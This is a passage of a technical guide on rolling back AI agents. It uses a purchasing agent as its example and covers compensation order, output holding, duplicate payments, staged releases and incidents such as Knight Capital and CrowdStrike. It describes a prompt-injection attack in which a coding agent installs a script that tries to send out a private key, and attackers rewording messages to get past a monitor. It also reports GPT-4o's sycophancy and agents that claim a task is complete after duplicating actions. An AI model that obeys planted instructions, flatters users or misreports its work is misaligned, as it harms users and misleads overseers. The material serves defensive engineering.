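Suppose the purchasing agent buys 20 chairs at $210 each. The total is $4,200, so no person has to approve it. The agent reserves the money in the budget, places the order, pays, and emails the supplier delivery instructions, including the access code for the loading bay.

| Step | Compensation | Cost | Time limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
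| Reserve | Release the money | None | Until the agent pays |
| Order | Cancel the order, or return the chairs | $40 to cancel, $420 to return | 24 hours to cancel, 30 days to return |
| Pay | Obtain a refund | $60 in bank charges and staff time | 30 days |
| Email | Change the access code | $150 | None for the code, but nothing erases what the supplier has read |

If something goes wrong after the payment, the software undoes its steps in reverse order. It obtains the refund, then cancels the order, then releases the reserved money. If it released the money first, another purchase could spend it before the refund arrived.

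The agent sends the email last because any earlier step can fail. Suppose that in 1,000 such purchases, the budget is too low 20 times, the chairs are out of stock 50 times and the bank rejects the payment 10 times. The table shows what the company would spend on compensation if the agent took the steps in different orders.

| Sequence | Compensation needed | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reserve, order, pay, email | 10 cancelled orders | $400 |
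| Reserve, pay, order, email | 50 refunds | $3,000 |
| Email, reserve, order, pay | 80 new access codes and 10 cancelled orders | $12,400 |

If the agent sends the email first, the company also gives its access code to 80 suppliers who will never deliver anything. When the email is the last step, only the email can still fail, and the agent can send it again.

Sometimes the buyer can't choose the sequence because the supplier insists on payment before accepting an order. The agent may then be able to use a card authorisation, which sets money aside without transferring it and is easy to undo. It can leave the transfer, which is hard to undo, until the supplier confirms the stock.

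The time limits matter as much as the costs. If the agent orders the chairs at 16:00 on Friday, the company can cancel for $40 until 16:00 on Saturday. A finance team that notices the mistake at 08:00 on Monday has to return the chairs at a cost of $420. The team must be able to detect a mistake, decide what to do and act before the limit expires. It could let the software cancel suspicious orders automatically at weekends, or stop the agent from placing such orders on Fridays.

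### The output commit problem

Suppose the agent emails the supplier the access code at 10:01, and the operator then restores a checkpoint from 10:00. The agent's records now show no email, but the supplier still has the code, and restoring the system can't change that. Computer scientists call this the output commit problem. Before a system releases an output, it must ensure that it will never need to return to a state from before the release. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* uses "the outside world" for everything that exchanges data with the system and cannot roll back. A printer is one example, because restoring the computer doesn't remove the ink from the page.

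The usual solution is to hold each output until the system can confirm the work that produced it. Sometimes the delay doesn't matter. If the chairs will arrive in a week, the delivery email can wait until a clerk has looked at the order the next morning. Holding is harder when the agent needs a reply before it can continue.

In *KAIROS*, Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026) built a system that holds an agent's outputs while the agent keeps working. The agent runs inside a virtual machine, and a monitor outside it can release, refuse or hold every file change and network request. Held file changes go into a copy that only the agent can see. Held requests wait at the boundary, and the agent receives a stand-in reply. If the agent needs the real reply, as when it fetches a web page, the monitor must release or refuse the request immediately.

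In one of their examples, a coding agent follows an attacker's guide and installs a script that runs whenever the agent saves a version of its code. Many legitimate guides call for similar scripts, so the monitor can't yet tell whether this one is malicious. It holds the script inside the virtual machine and lets the agent continue. The next time the agent saves its code, the script runs and tries to send the user's private key to the attacker. The monitor blocks the request and discards the script. Nothing has to be undone, because neither the script nor the key ever left the virtual machine.

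Written rules decide most cases. In ordinary AgentDojo tasks, they released 83% of the agent's outputs without further review. A second language model judges the outputs that the monitor holds, but it can't release any that the rules have refused.

On AgentDojo with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Kairos reduced the share of successful attacks from 47.0% to 2.7%. The agent completed 85.1% of ordinary tasks, about the same as the 82.7% it completed without a defence. Hempel and colleagues also tried a stricter version that refused everything the rules couldn't clear. A single run showed no improvement in stopping attacks, and the agent completed only 42.7% of ordinary tasks. The rules therefore provided most of the security, while holding and reviewing doubtful outputs kept the agent useful.

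Holding reduces performance more when it happens repeatedly. On a benchmark of more open-ended tasks, agents that continued past one held output kept 90% of their usual performance under attack, but those that continued past two or more kept only 62%. Later steps often depend on a result that the agent doesn't have yet. Kairos also can't restore the agent's context, so when it discards a held action, it can only notify the agent that the action didn't happen.

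Two further points limit what an operator can conclude. The benchmarks use simulated tools, so Hempel and colleagues tested Kairos's decisions through an adapter and measured the virtual machine's speed separately. When attackers rewrote their messages to get past the defence, 8.8% of attacks succeeded, compared with 52.4% with no defence. The successful attacks targeted tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document's instructions, so the finance team should never give the purchasing agent an instruction such as "Pay whatever this invoice asks for".

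### How many research systems include a rollback

Few published agent systems include rollback. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works related to agents that keep information from one task to the next. Only 27 of them (about 6%) included a rollback mechanism, and none of those reported how often recovery succeeded after corruption or what resources it used. By comparison, 269 works dealt with retrieving stored information.

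The 27 works cover three kinds of rollback: restoring the agent's own stored information, compensating for a half-finished task, and undoing an effect on the outside world. The purchasing agent most needs the last kind, which Ding and colleagues say is rarer than one might expect from the total.

The exact number of works that include rollback is uncertain. When a second person classified a sample of the works, the two agreed on only 11 of the 19 that at least one of them had marked as including it. The survey also covers only a sample of the literature, although Ding and colleagues searched specifically for work on rollback, which should have raised the count. Their search ended in June 2026, before AgentRewind and Kairos appeared. Even if the true figure were three times as high, more than four-fifths of the works would lack rollback.

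### Physical harm and disclosed information

If the shuttle injures a pedestrian, the operator or its insurer can pay for treatment and lost earnings, but no rollback can undo the injury. The specification therefore has to rely mainly on prevention, such as the backup controller that brakes before the end of the route, and on delay. Keeping the shuttle still after a collision until a person has looked underneath is a way of holding an output, because it delays a movement that could not be undone.

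If an access code, password or card number is disclosed, the company can issue a new one, which makes the disclosed copy useless. This doesn't work for a supplier's confidential bid or an employee's medical record. A recipient may promise to delete the file, but the company can't verify that every copy is gone. The purchasing agent should therefore have no access to medical records, and a person should approve any email that contains part of a bid.

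Information can be hard to remove even from the agent's own system. Ding and colleagues point out that a deleted fact may survive in summaries, search indexes and other records the software made from the original. If the purchasing agent receives a rival's bid by mistake, the rollback condition should cover all of these records as well as the email, and the check that the rollback worked should include a search for the bid's contents.

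## How rollbacks go wrong

A rollback can restore every file and record correctly and still do damage. The restored agent may repeat a payment, reuse an approval or rely on facts that have since changed.

### Paying twice

When an ordinary program restarts from a checkpoint, it runs the same code on the same data, so it can send the same request again. Many services rely on this to detect duplicates. The program attaches a unique reference, called an idempotency key, to each request, and a bank that receives the same key twice pays only once. A language model has to write its request again after a restart, and the second version can differ from the first. Even at the setting meant to make the model's output repeatable, rounding differences in the processors can change the text.

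Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, follow the consequences through a $500 transfer:

1. The software saves a checkpoint.
2. The agent creates a reference and sends $500 to Bob, and the bank pays.
3. The agent asks another service to confirm the receipt, and a malformed reply crashes it.
4. The software restores the checkpoint, which contains no record of the transfer.
5. The agent creates a new reference and sends $500 again. The bank finds no match and pays.

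Bob now has $1,000, and each payment looks legitimate in the bank's records. In tests with a simulated bank, all 10 restored runs produced a duplicate payment, and none of the 10 runs without a restore did. The researchers placed every checkpoint just before the payment, so the test doesn't measure how often a restore causes a duplicate in ordinary use.

They also surveyed 12 frameworks for building agents and found that none guarantees that an action on an outside service happens only once. Users of one framework had reported repeated emails, and users of another had reported repeated card charges.

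An agent can repeat an action even when it remembers the first attempt. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine recent models that still had that memory. When a service carried out a request but its reply got lost, the six strongest models repeated the action in only 0.5% of cases, because they checked before retrying. When the first request was still on its way, the check found nothing and they repeated the action in 56% of cases. When every such action could carry a key, duplicates fell from 28% to 4% across the four models in that comparison. No retry that reused its original key caused a duplicate.

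Idempotency keys prevent duplicate actions only if the receiving service checks them. In *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), only three of the 12 test workflows used a service that did. Those three had no duplicates when the agent sent keys. In five workflows without any protection against duplicates, retrying after a lost reply duplicated the action every time.

Changing when the software records an action doesn't solve the problem either. Wu, Li and colleagues (*Safe to Resume?*, 2026) built 96 workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed resources, and interrupted each one between the action and the record of it. When the software acted first, recovery failed in 90 workflows because the restored agent could repeat the action. When it recorded the action first, recovery failed in 93 because the agent could skip an action that had never happened.

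For the purchasing agent, the payment service should build the key itself from the invoice number, so that the agent's wording doesn't matter. Duplicate orders are harder to prevent, because no invoice exists yet and a restored agent might choose a different supplier. The ordering system can give each purchase request a number before the agent starts work, and accept only one order per number.

### Approvals that become usable again

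Suppose a manager approves $6,000 for invoice 17, the agent pays it, and the operator then restores the agent to its state just after the approval. The agent now has the approval but no record of using it. If the payment service checks only that the approval is genuine, it will accept the approval a second time.

The service that accepts approvals can prevent their reuse by keeping a record of those already used. When Zheng and colleagues tested a simulated service that checked only the digital signature, both attempts to reuse an approval succeeded. A service that also kept such a record rejected every attempt. Two attempts are very few, but the result follows directly from how the two services work.

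The list also has to be stored outside anything a rollback restores. Users of HashiCorp Vault, a program that stores passwords and other secrets, reported a related bug in which a single-use token reappeared after somebody restored Vault's database. Tying each approval to one invoice and one sum, as the purchasing agent's approval rule does, limits the damage if the list fails.

### Replaying the result or declaring a new branch

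ACRFence is also the name of the remedy that Zheng and colleagues propose for both problems. A component between the agent and its tools would log every irreversible action. After a restore, a language model would compare each new request with the log and choose one of three responses:

- If the request has the same purpose as a logged one, the component returns the recorded result without repeating the action.
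- If it differs in something important, such as the recipient, the component blocks it and shows the earlier action. The request can proceed only as part of an explicitly declared new branch of the work.
- If it reuses a spent approval, the component tells the agent before the request goes out.

Zheng and colleagues did not implement this, so their experiments support the diagnosis but do not test the remedy. They acknowledge that the comparing model could misclassify requests or that an attacker could deceive it. Mistakes in either direction would matter. For example, if the company really wanted a second batch of 20 identical chairs, the component might return the old confirmation, and the second batch would not arrive.

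*When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (2026), a later paper with the same lead author, describes a stricter check in which a program examines the record of what the agent did and returns either every safe way to proceed or a proof that none exists. This avoids relying on a language model's judgement, but the record has to be complete, because the program can't account for a payment that nobody logged.

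### Restoring a state that no longer fits

Wu and colleagues identified five ways a correctly restored checkpoint can mislead an agent. They then looked for these problems in 1,735 task runs across five systems, restoring one randomly chosen checkpoint in each run.

| Failure | Example | Share of runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The checkpoint leaves something out | The agent's notes say a file passed its checks, but the file has returned to an unchecked version | 67.2% |
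| Saved parts come from different moments | The notes say the tests passed, but the files date from before the repair | 28.2% |
| The outside world has changed | A restored mailing list includes somebody who has left the company | 11.4% |
| The second attempt turns out differently | A random selection of tests misses a defect that the first selection found | 67.7% |
| The record of an outside action disappears | The agent creates a login credential, forgets it and creates another, leaving the first one active | 2.3% |

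Wu and colleagues counted a mismatch if it *could* change the outcome of the task, so these figures don't mean that two-thirds of rollbacks cause harm. The 2.3% is probably too low for a purchasing agent, because few of the test tasks had lasting effects on outside services.

Saving more of the system helps with some of these failures. E2B, which saves a virtual computer's files and memory together, had no cases of the first two. It still had the other three, because no snapshot includes the outside world. Data from an abandoned attempt can also remain on the server that runs the language model. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites tests in which such data changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, even though the abandoned text was no longer in the request.

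The shuttle could have the same problem. If its software restores a 14:00 route plan at 14:20, the plan won't include a road closure announced at 14:10. The specification should make the shuttle fetch current closures before it moves. The purchasing agent should likewise recheck prices, approvals and bank details.

Saved notes should also avoid terms whose meaning depends on when somebody reads them. Wu and colleagues found 1,357 uses of such terms, most often "now" and "current state". "The current price is $210" is misleading after a restore and could be replaced with "$210 on 3 March, quotation 88", which remains accurate.

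### Restoring the cause of the failure

A checkpoint may also contain the mistake that made the rollback necessary. Wang, Wen and colleagues examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026). They judged that restoring the agents' own state to just before the mistake would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault lay in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, so the agents would probably have made the same mistake again after a rollback.

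Mistakes also tended to occur long before their effects were visible. In the larger of the two collections studied, the median mistake occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the mistake and the visible failure was 67% of the run's length. Rolling back to the latest checkpoint would therefore often restore a state that already contained the mistake.

In 68 of the 95 runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only seven. Agents or their tools flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the faulty information. Agents typically changed the next step but kept the false belief behind it.

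This is weaker evidence about recovery in general, because the sample contained only failed runs, which left out any that recovered completely. A language model did the classification, and no human checked its consistency. Still, an operator should identify the mistake before choosing a checkpoint. If the purchasing agent bought the wrong chairs because the purchasing policy lists the wrong model number, an agent restored without correcting the policy will order the same chairs again.

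### Erasing other people's work and the evidence

Zheng and colleagues' survey includes a report from users of Cursor, a programming tool, that undoing one agent's work also reverted the work of unrelated agents. People can lose work in the same way. For example, a full restore would delete the phone number the clerk corrected.

To keep such corrections, the software can compare each entry's current value with the one the agent wrote. Suppose the purchasing agent wrongly changed the delivery instructions for 40 suppliers, and colleagues then corrected three by hand. The software restores the 37 entries that still have the agent's value and passes the other three to a person. This comparison still misses indirect effects, such as a delivery that a colleague booked using the wrong instructions. Ding and colleagues point out that one change to shared information can affect people who had no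 part in making it.

They also identify a gap in research on undoing an action after the permission behind it has expired. The purchasing agent could easily have this problem. The finance team's first response to an unauthorised edit is to remove the agent's access, which would make a rollback that uses the agent's login fail, so the rollback software needs its own login.

A restore can also destroy the evidence that investigators need. In Wu and colleagues' credential example, the rollback erases the only record of the first credential, so nobody knows to cancel it. The operator should keep the trace out of the rollback and save a copy of the faulty state before restoring anything. Investigators should also compare approvals with payments, because a duplicate payment can look normal in either list alone.

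### Interrupting runs that would have succeeded

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, trained a small model to predict when an agent would fail. Whenever the model predicted failure, the software undid the agent's last action and let it try again. Given one example from a failing run and one from a successful run, the model rated the failing one as riskier about 94% of the time. Yet with one of the three agents tested, the success rate on a set of research questions fell from 64% to 38%.

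The reason is that a rollback can ruin a good run as well as rescue a bad one. Let p be the share of runs that would fail without intervention, r the share of those that the intervention rescues, and d the share of successful runs that it ruins. Then:

> change in success rate = p·r − (1 − p)·d

Automatic rollbacks help only if p is greater than d / (r + d), where p is the share of runs that would otherwise fail, r is the share of those runs that rollbacks rescue, and d is the share of the remaining runs that they ruin. Suppose 5% of the purchasing agent's runs would fail, and rollbacks rescue 60% of those but ruin 10% of the rest. In 100 runs they would rescue 3 and ruin 9.5, so the success rate would fall from 95% to 88.5%. At these rates, rollbacks would help only if more than about 14% of runs were failing.

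Vasudev and colleagues found that rollbacks brought small gains where failure was common. In a pilot test on simulated household tasks, an agent failed in 89% of runs. r was about 12% and d about 56%, which gives a threshold of 82%. In the full test, rollbacks raised the agent's success rate from 5.8% to at most 7.9%.

Even a milder intervention can do damage. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, started pairs of runs from the same point and had the agent look at its surroundings again in only one run of each pair. Across 106 household tasks, the extra look rescued 2 runs and ruined 6 when the agent's information was correct, and rescued 17 and ruined 10 when that information was out of date.

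An operator should reserve automatic rollbacks for definite breaches, such as an unauthorised edit, and use a prediction of failure only to request a review. Rolling back to an earlier version can also make a problem worse, as it did at the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012.

### Rehearsing a rollback

Ordinary tests reveal little about recovery. In the main UndoBench study, two small models completed 83.5% of tasks when nothing went wrong. After a lost reply, they recovered in only 46.7% of the cases they could otherwise complete. The operator should therefore rehearse rollbacks on a copy of the system, with a simulated bank and test suppliers.

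The first five rows below use the points of interruption that Sah and colleagues list. The others cover the remaining failures.

| What to break | What counts as a pass |
| --- | --- |
| Cut the connection before a payment request reaches the bank | The bank pays once after the agent resumes |
| Interrupt a batch of ten payments after the fifth | The bank makes each of the ten payments once |
| Lose the bank's reply after it has paid | The bank does not pay again |
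| Crash the agent after the reply arrives but before the next checkpoint | The bank does not pay again, and the agent's records show the payment |
| Interrupt a refund | The company receives one refund |
| Delay the first payment request until after the retry | The bank pays once |
| Restore the agent to just after an approval that it has used | The payment service refuses the approval |
| Change a supplier's bank details after the checkpoint | The agent notices the change and asks a person |
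| Have a colleague correct a record before the rollback | The correction survives |
| Remove the agent's login before the rollback | The rollback still works |
| Close a road after saving the shuttle's route plan | The shuttle, on a test track, does not move until it has the closure |

Each broken run needs a matching run with no fault, so that the team can separate a failure to recover from a failure to do the task. The team should then measure:

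- duplicate and missing actions, according to the bank's and suppliers' own records
- the time from the trigger to a confirmed recovery, compared with the deadline in the rollback condition
- corrections by other people that the rollback erased
- undone actions that are missing from the trace
- healthy runs that the rollback ruined

The outside records matter because agents in Li's tests reported the task complete in 90% of the episodes where they had duplicated an action.

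Rollback tests should allow no duplicate payments, reused approvals, erased corrections or gaps in the trace. If 300 varied restores produce no duplicate payment, the earlier formula for clean test records gives an upper bound of about 1% on the duplicate rate. At that rate, weekly restores could still produce a duplicate payment about every two years.

Automatic rollbacks also need to rescue more runs than they ruin. Vasudev and colleagues suggest a pilot of 50 tasks, but an agent that fails 5% of the time would fail only two or three of them, too few to estimate r, the share of failing runs that rollbacks rescue. The team can instead estimate r from runs that it breaks on purpose, provided the faults resemble real ones. It can estimate d, the share of healthy runs that rollbacks ruin, from healthy runs. If r is 60%, rollbacks help this agent only if d is below about 3.2%. The team would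 need about 95 healthy runs, none of them ruined, to be reasonably confident of that.

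## Releasing a new version and reverting it

To roll back to an earlier version, the operator needs to know exactly what that version consisted of. A faulty update does less damage if the operator notices the problem while the new version is still handling only a few purchases.

### What makes up a version

A version of an ordinary program is mostly code. The survey *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) also includes an agent's prompts, tools, permissions and approval policies in its version. The purchasing agent has at least seven parts to record, and reverting only one of them can cause a new fault.

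| Part | In the purchasing agent | What can go wrong if only this part goes back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | A dated release of a language model | The older model follows the newer instructions less reliably |
| Instructions | The prompt and the purchasing policy | The old prompt refers to a tool that no longer exists |
| Tools | The programs that order, pay and email | The old payment tool omits the invoice number, so the payment service can't detect duplicates |
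| Permissions | Its accounts and approved suppliers | The agent can again pay a supplier that the finance team has removed |
| Memory | Notes on suppliers and past orders | The old notes omit last week's order, so the agent places it again |
| Rules | The monitor's formulas | The old monitor looks for an event that the new payment tool records under another name, so it checks nothing |
| Data format | How shared records store sums and dates | The new software reads $3,000 as 3,000 cents, or $30 |

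The data format can also cause errors when the software is reverted but its data is not. Suppose the new version stores sums in cents, so it records the remaining budget of $3,000 as 300,000. The old version reads this as $300,000 and overspends. In *The Rollback Is the Product*, the software blogger paddo (2026) recommends adding the new format before removing the old one, and keeping both until nobody needs to revert to the old version. The new version would then store every sum in dollars as well as in cents.

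The safest default is to revert all the parts together, with a short list of exceptions. For example, reverting should not restore access that the finance team removed for security reasons or reopen any loophole that the team closed after an incident.

An agent's memory needs particular care because it changes between releases. *ChronoMem* (2026) warns that without version control, agents are open to accumulated errors and deliberately planted information, and it proposes saving dated snapshots. LinkedIn's customer-support agent keeps long-term knowledge only in numbered files that have passed an evaluation, according to *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (2026). If a new set of prompts or search settings fails its checks in service, the system can return to the previous set.

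The operator must also record the exact model. OpenAI's *Changelog* says the company regularly replaces the model behind the name "chat-latest", so an operator who recorded that name as the known-good version might get a different model after a rollback. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends recording the versions of the model, prompt, tools and policy in every trace. Investigators can then tell which version made a bad payment.

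### Releasing in stages

A staged release begins with shadow running, in which the old version does the real work while the new version receives copies of the same requests and the software discards its output. Google's *Canarying Releases* calls this "teeing" and warns that it is less reliable for systems that store information, because the two versions can affect each other. Shadow running also can't show how a supplier would have answered the new version's email, because the email is never sent.

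The operator then gives the new version a small share of the live requests, which is known as a canary release. If the new version receives 5% of requests and fails on 20% of those, it adds one percentage point to the overall failure rate. The small share limits the damage but also makes the fault easy to miss, so the operator has to measure each version separately.

Google advises against replacing the old version completely and then comparing results from before and after the change. If the finance team installed a new agent on a Monday, it would compare weekday results with those from the weekend before. Running both versions at once avoids this problem, provided they don't interfere with each other. If both agents draw on one budget, the new one could spend it all and make the old one's purchases fail, so each needs its own share.

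Companies release new versions at different speeds. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) describes starting each new version with 1–5% of traffic. According to paddo, the web-hosting company Vercel releases to 5%, 10%, 25% and then 50% of users, spending six hours at each stage, while Amazon can take most of a week. The payments company Stripe released its payment software 5,978 times in a year and automatically reversed 1,100 of those releases (18%), but didn't report how many of the reversals were false alarms.

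Each stage needs a rollback condition set in advance. Otherwise a team that has spent months on a new version may excuse a bad result.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose the old agent breaks a minor rule, such as attaching a quotation to every order, in 1% of its runs. The team wants to know if the new version's rate has risen to 2%. It chooses a test with a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none (the "level") and an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real (the "power"). With p as the old rate and q as the new one, each version needs about n runs:

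> n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (q − p)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For a rise from 1% to 2%, n is 7.84 × (0.0099 + 0.0196) / 0.0001, or about 2,300 runs in each group. The last column below assumes that each version handles half of the agent's 200 weekly purchases.

| Rise in the breach rate | Runs for each version | Time needed |
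| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% to 10% | 100 | 1 week |
| 1% to 5% | 280 | 3 weeks |
| 1% to 2% | 2,300 | 23 weeks |
| 0.1% to 0.2% | 23,500 | 4.5 years |
| 0.01% to 0.02% | 235,000 | 45 years |

Sending only 5% of purchases to the new version makes this slower still. The larger group on the old version slightly reduces the number of runs the new version needs, to about 1,600, but at ten purchases a week those would take three years. A company with millions of customers could collect them in minutes. The finance team can instead replay its last 2,300 purchases, about twelve weeks' worth, through both versions on a copy of the system with a simulated bank. The replay has the same weakness as shadow running, so it only supplements the live stages.

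### Checking more than once

The formula assumes that the team looks at the results once, after all 2,300 runs. In practice people check every day, hoping to catch a bad release early. Each check is another chance for a false alarm, so the chance of at least one false alarm rises from 5% with a single check to about 19% with ten evenly spaced checks and about 25% with twenty. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) reports that developers at Netflix checked results repeatedly with tests designed for a single use.

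A sequential test allows any number of checks. A simple one for the purchasing agent keeps a score that starts at 1. Each run that breaks the rule doubles the score, and each run that complies multiplies it by 0.98/0.99, which lowers it by about 1%. These factors are the probability of the result at a 2% breach rate divided by its probability at 1%. If the true rate is still 1%, the score on average stays where it is:

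> 0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × (0.98/0.99) = 1

A score that starts at 1, never becomes negative and has this property has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The team can therefore check the score after every run, roll back when it reaches 20, and keep the overall chance of a false alarm at or below 5%. If five breaches, spread evenly over the first 99 runs, have brought the score to about 12, a breach on the next run doubles it to about 25 and the team rolls back the new version.

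This test takes about 50 runs on average to raise the alarm if the true rate is 10%, and about 800 if it is 2%. The second figure is lower than 2,300 partly because the test treats the old version's rate of 1% as known. If breaches become more common for both versions at the end of the financial year, the test will raise the alarm even if the new version is no worse than the old one. Lindon and colleagues' method avoids this by comparing the two versions while both are running.

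Their method also compares the whole range of results, not just the average. At Netflix, a new version could leave the average delay before a film starts unchanged while making a few viewers wait much longer. The purchasing agent might likewise place most orders slightly faster but leave a few unsent for days. Lindon and colleagues add a rule that ends the test once any remaining difference is too small to matter, because the test of a good release might otherwise never finish.

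### Severe events and the release plan

For rare, severe events, the team should return all work to the old version after one confirmed case instead of waiting for statistical evidence. If the agent sends money to a thief once in 10,000 purchases, finding out whether the rate has doubled would mean waiting for another theft. The old version might have made the same mistake, which the team can check by giving it the same invoice on a copy of the system. Pausing the new version in the meantime causes little disruption because the old version is still running.

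A collision with a person should end the shuttle's release at once, but its makers can also use the robustness value that every journey gives for the following-distance rule. If the new driving software regularly leaves smaller margins than the old software on the same route, they can revert it before anyone is hurt.

A release plan for the purchasing agent could look like this.

| Stage | Length | What sends the work back to the old version |
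| --- | --- | --- |
| Shadow running on every purchase | 4 weeks, 800 purchases | The new version proposes a payment above $5,000 without approval, which cancels the release |
| 5% of live purchases | 2 weeks, 20 purchases | Any severe event or crash |
| 25% of live purchases | 4 weeks including a month-end, 200 purchases | Any severe event, or a breach score of 20 |
| All purchases | The old version stays ready for 8 more weeks | The same as the previous stage |

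Scoring starts with the first live purchase. It would probably detect a breach rate of 10% during the 25% stage, but would on average take until about three weeks after the full release to detect a rate of 2%. This delay is why the old version has to stay ready for so long.

### Knight Capital: the old version was no longer safe

On 1 August 2012 the American broker Knight Capital lost control of its order router, the program that splits customers' orders and sends the pieces to exchanges. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reports what the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found when it investigated.

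Knight was preparing for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. From 27 July it installed new code on a few servers at a time, but a technician missed one of the eight servers and no second person checked. The missed server still contained Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight had moved the code that signalled to Power Peg that an order was complete, and it never retested Power Peg afterwards. The new code reused the on/off flag that had once activated Power Peg.

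When orders carrying the flag arrived on 1 August, seven servers handled them correctly. The eighth started Power Peg, which did not register that customer orders had already been filled and kept sending more orders. The router made 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes, and Knight lost over $460 million.

While trying to stop this, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. Incoming orders still carried the flag, which now activated Power Peg on those servers too. The old code had been harmless only as long as no order used the flag. Knight had reverted the code but not the flag's new meaning, which was also part of the version.

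The staged release didn't reveal the problem because the exchange's programme only began on 1 August, so no earlier stage received its orders. From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails mentioning "Power Peg disabled", but nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.

The SEC concluded that Knight needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. A suitable instruction would have been: "If the router sends more orders than customers have placed, disconnect it before changing its software." Following it would have required a control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it, which Knight didn't have. Even a perfect software rollback would have left Knight with billions of dollars in unwanted positions. Knight later agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges (SEC, 2013).

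### CrowdStrike: the correction could not reach the machines

CrowdStrike's security program, Falcon, runs on its customers' computers. According to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* (2024), the program receives small configuration files several times a day so it can respond to new methods of attack. On 19 July 2024 one of these files made Windows computers crash. The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but the file had already affected 8.5 million devices, according to Doan and Day's *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft Windows devices* (2024).

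The cause was a mismatch between two parts of the version. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the definition for this type of file listed 21 inputs, while the program supplied only 20. Earlier files and the files CrowdStrike used in its tests accepted any value for the 21st input, so the program never had to read it. The July file required a particular value, so the program tried to read an input that didn't exist, and Windows crashed.

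CrowdStrike already released its program in stages, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But it did not release its configuration files in stages, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). If a first stage had covered 1% of the affected machines, and CrowdStrike had noticed the crashes before continuing, about 85,000 machines would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

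The rollback worked only on computers that could stay running long enough to download the corrected file. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) gives manual steps for the rest. Some of those computers also needed a recovery key for their encrypted disks. By 29 July, ten days after the faulty update, about 99% of the usual number of machines were online.

CrowdStrike's plan lacked a way to restore a machine that couldn't start. Each computer could, for example, have kept the previous file and returned to it after two failed starts, without contacting anyone. The shuttle's makers can do the same by keeping the previous driving software in separate storage and adding a small independent program that restores it while the shuttle is parked.

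CrowdStrike has since begun releasing its configuration files in stages, with a waiting period after each, and lets customers choose when to receive them. Microsoft now requires security companies in its partner programme to release updates gradually, according to *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft has also added a feature that lets PCs fetch a repair over the internet when they can't start. The analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2025) points out that Microsoft still has to provide the repair, and that somebody may still have to visit each PC if its disk is encrypted.

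### GPT-4o: no test for the fault

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025, and finished the next day. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the problem was clear by Sunday. That night the company changed the model's instructions to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

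OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response. OpenAI's Model Spec discouraged sycophancy, but none of the tests it used to decide on the release measured it.

A longer first stage might not have helped, because OpenAI was measuring whether users liked the answers, and people often like flattery. The update's training had also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users, which OpenAI believes weakened the training signal that had limited sycophancy. The plan needed a separate measurement of sycophancy with a limit, such as "Roll back if the new model agrees with users' false statements more often than the old model on the same 1,000 conversations."

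Afterwards OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when user trials look good. It also planned to let some users opt in to an early trial, and promised to publish the known limitations of each update.

Similarly, a year later, Anthropic released changes that made its coding agent, Claude Code, worse, even though weeks of internal testing had found no decline, according to paddo. Anthropic promised to release changes more gradually, with a waiting period for those that might make the model less capable. For the purchasing agent, the waiting period should include a month-end, since the finance team may notice some duplicate payments only when it reconciles the accounts.

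### When the earlier model no longer exists

OpenAI could restore the earlier GPT-4o because it still had a copy. An operator who rents a model from a provider can lose that option. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026, two months after announcing the date, and Anthropic's *Model deprecations* states that requests to a retired model fail. A purchasing agent whose known-good version used Sonnet 4.5 would have lost its rollback target when the model was retired. Anthropic keeps the weights of retired models and hopes to make the models publicly available again, but operators can't use them in the meantime.

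Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models and three for specialised ones, but may withdraw preview models with as little as two weeks' notice. However, it gave three months' notice for the versions of GPT-4o that developers use, which shut down on 14 January 2027. When a model is withdrawn, customers also lose any versions of it they have adapted with their own training data.

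The provider can also withdraw other parts of a version. OpenAI has scheduled its service for storing reusable prompts to end on 30 November 2026, so operators need their own copies of their instructions. Anthropic's newer models reject requests that change "temperature", a setting that controls how much a model's answers vary. If an operator used a newer model with old settings that change it, every request would fail.

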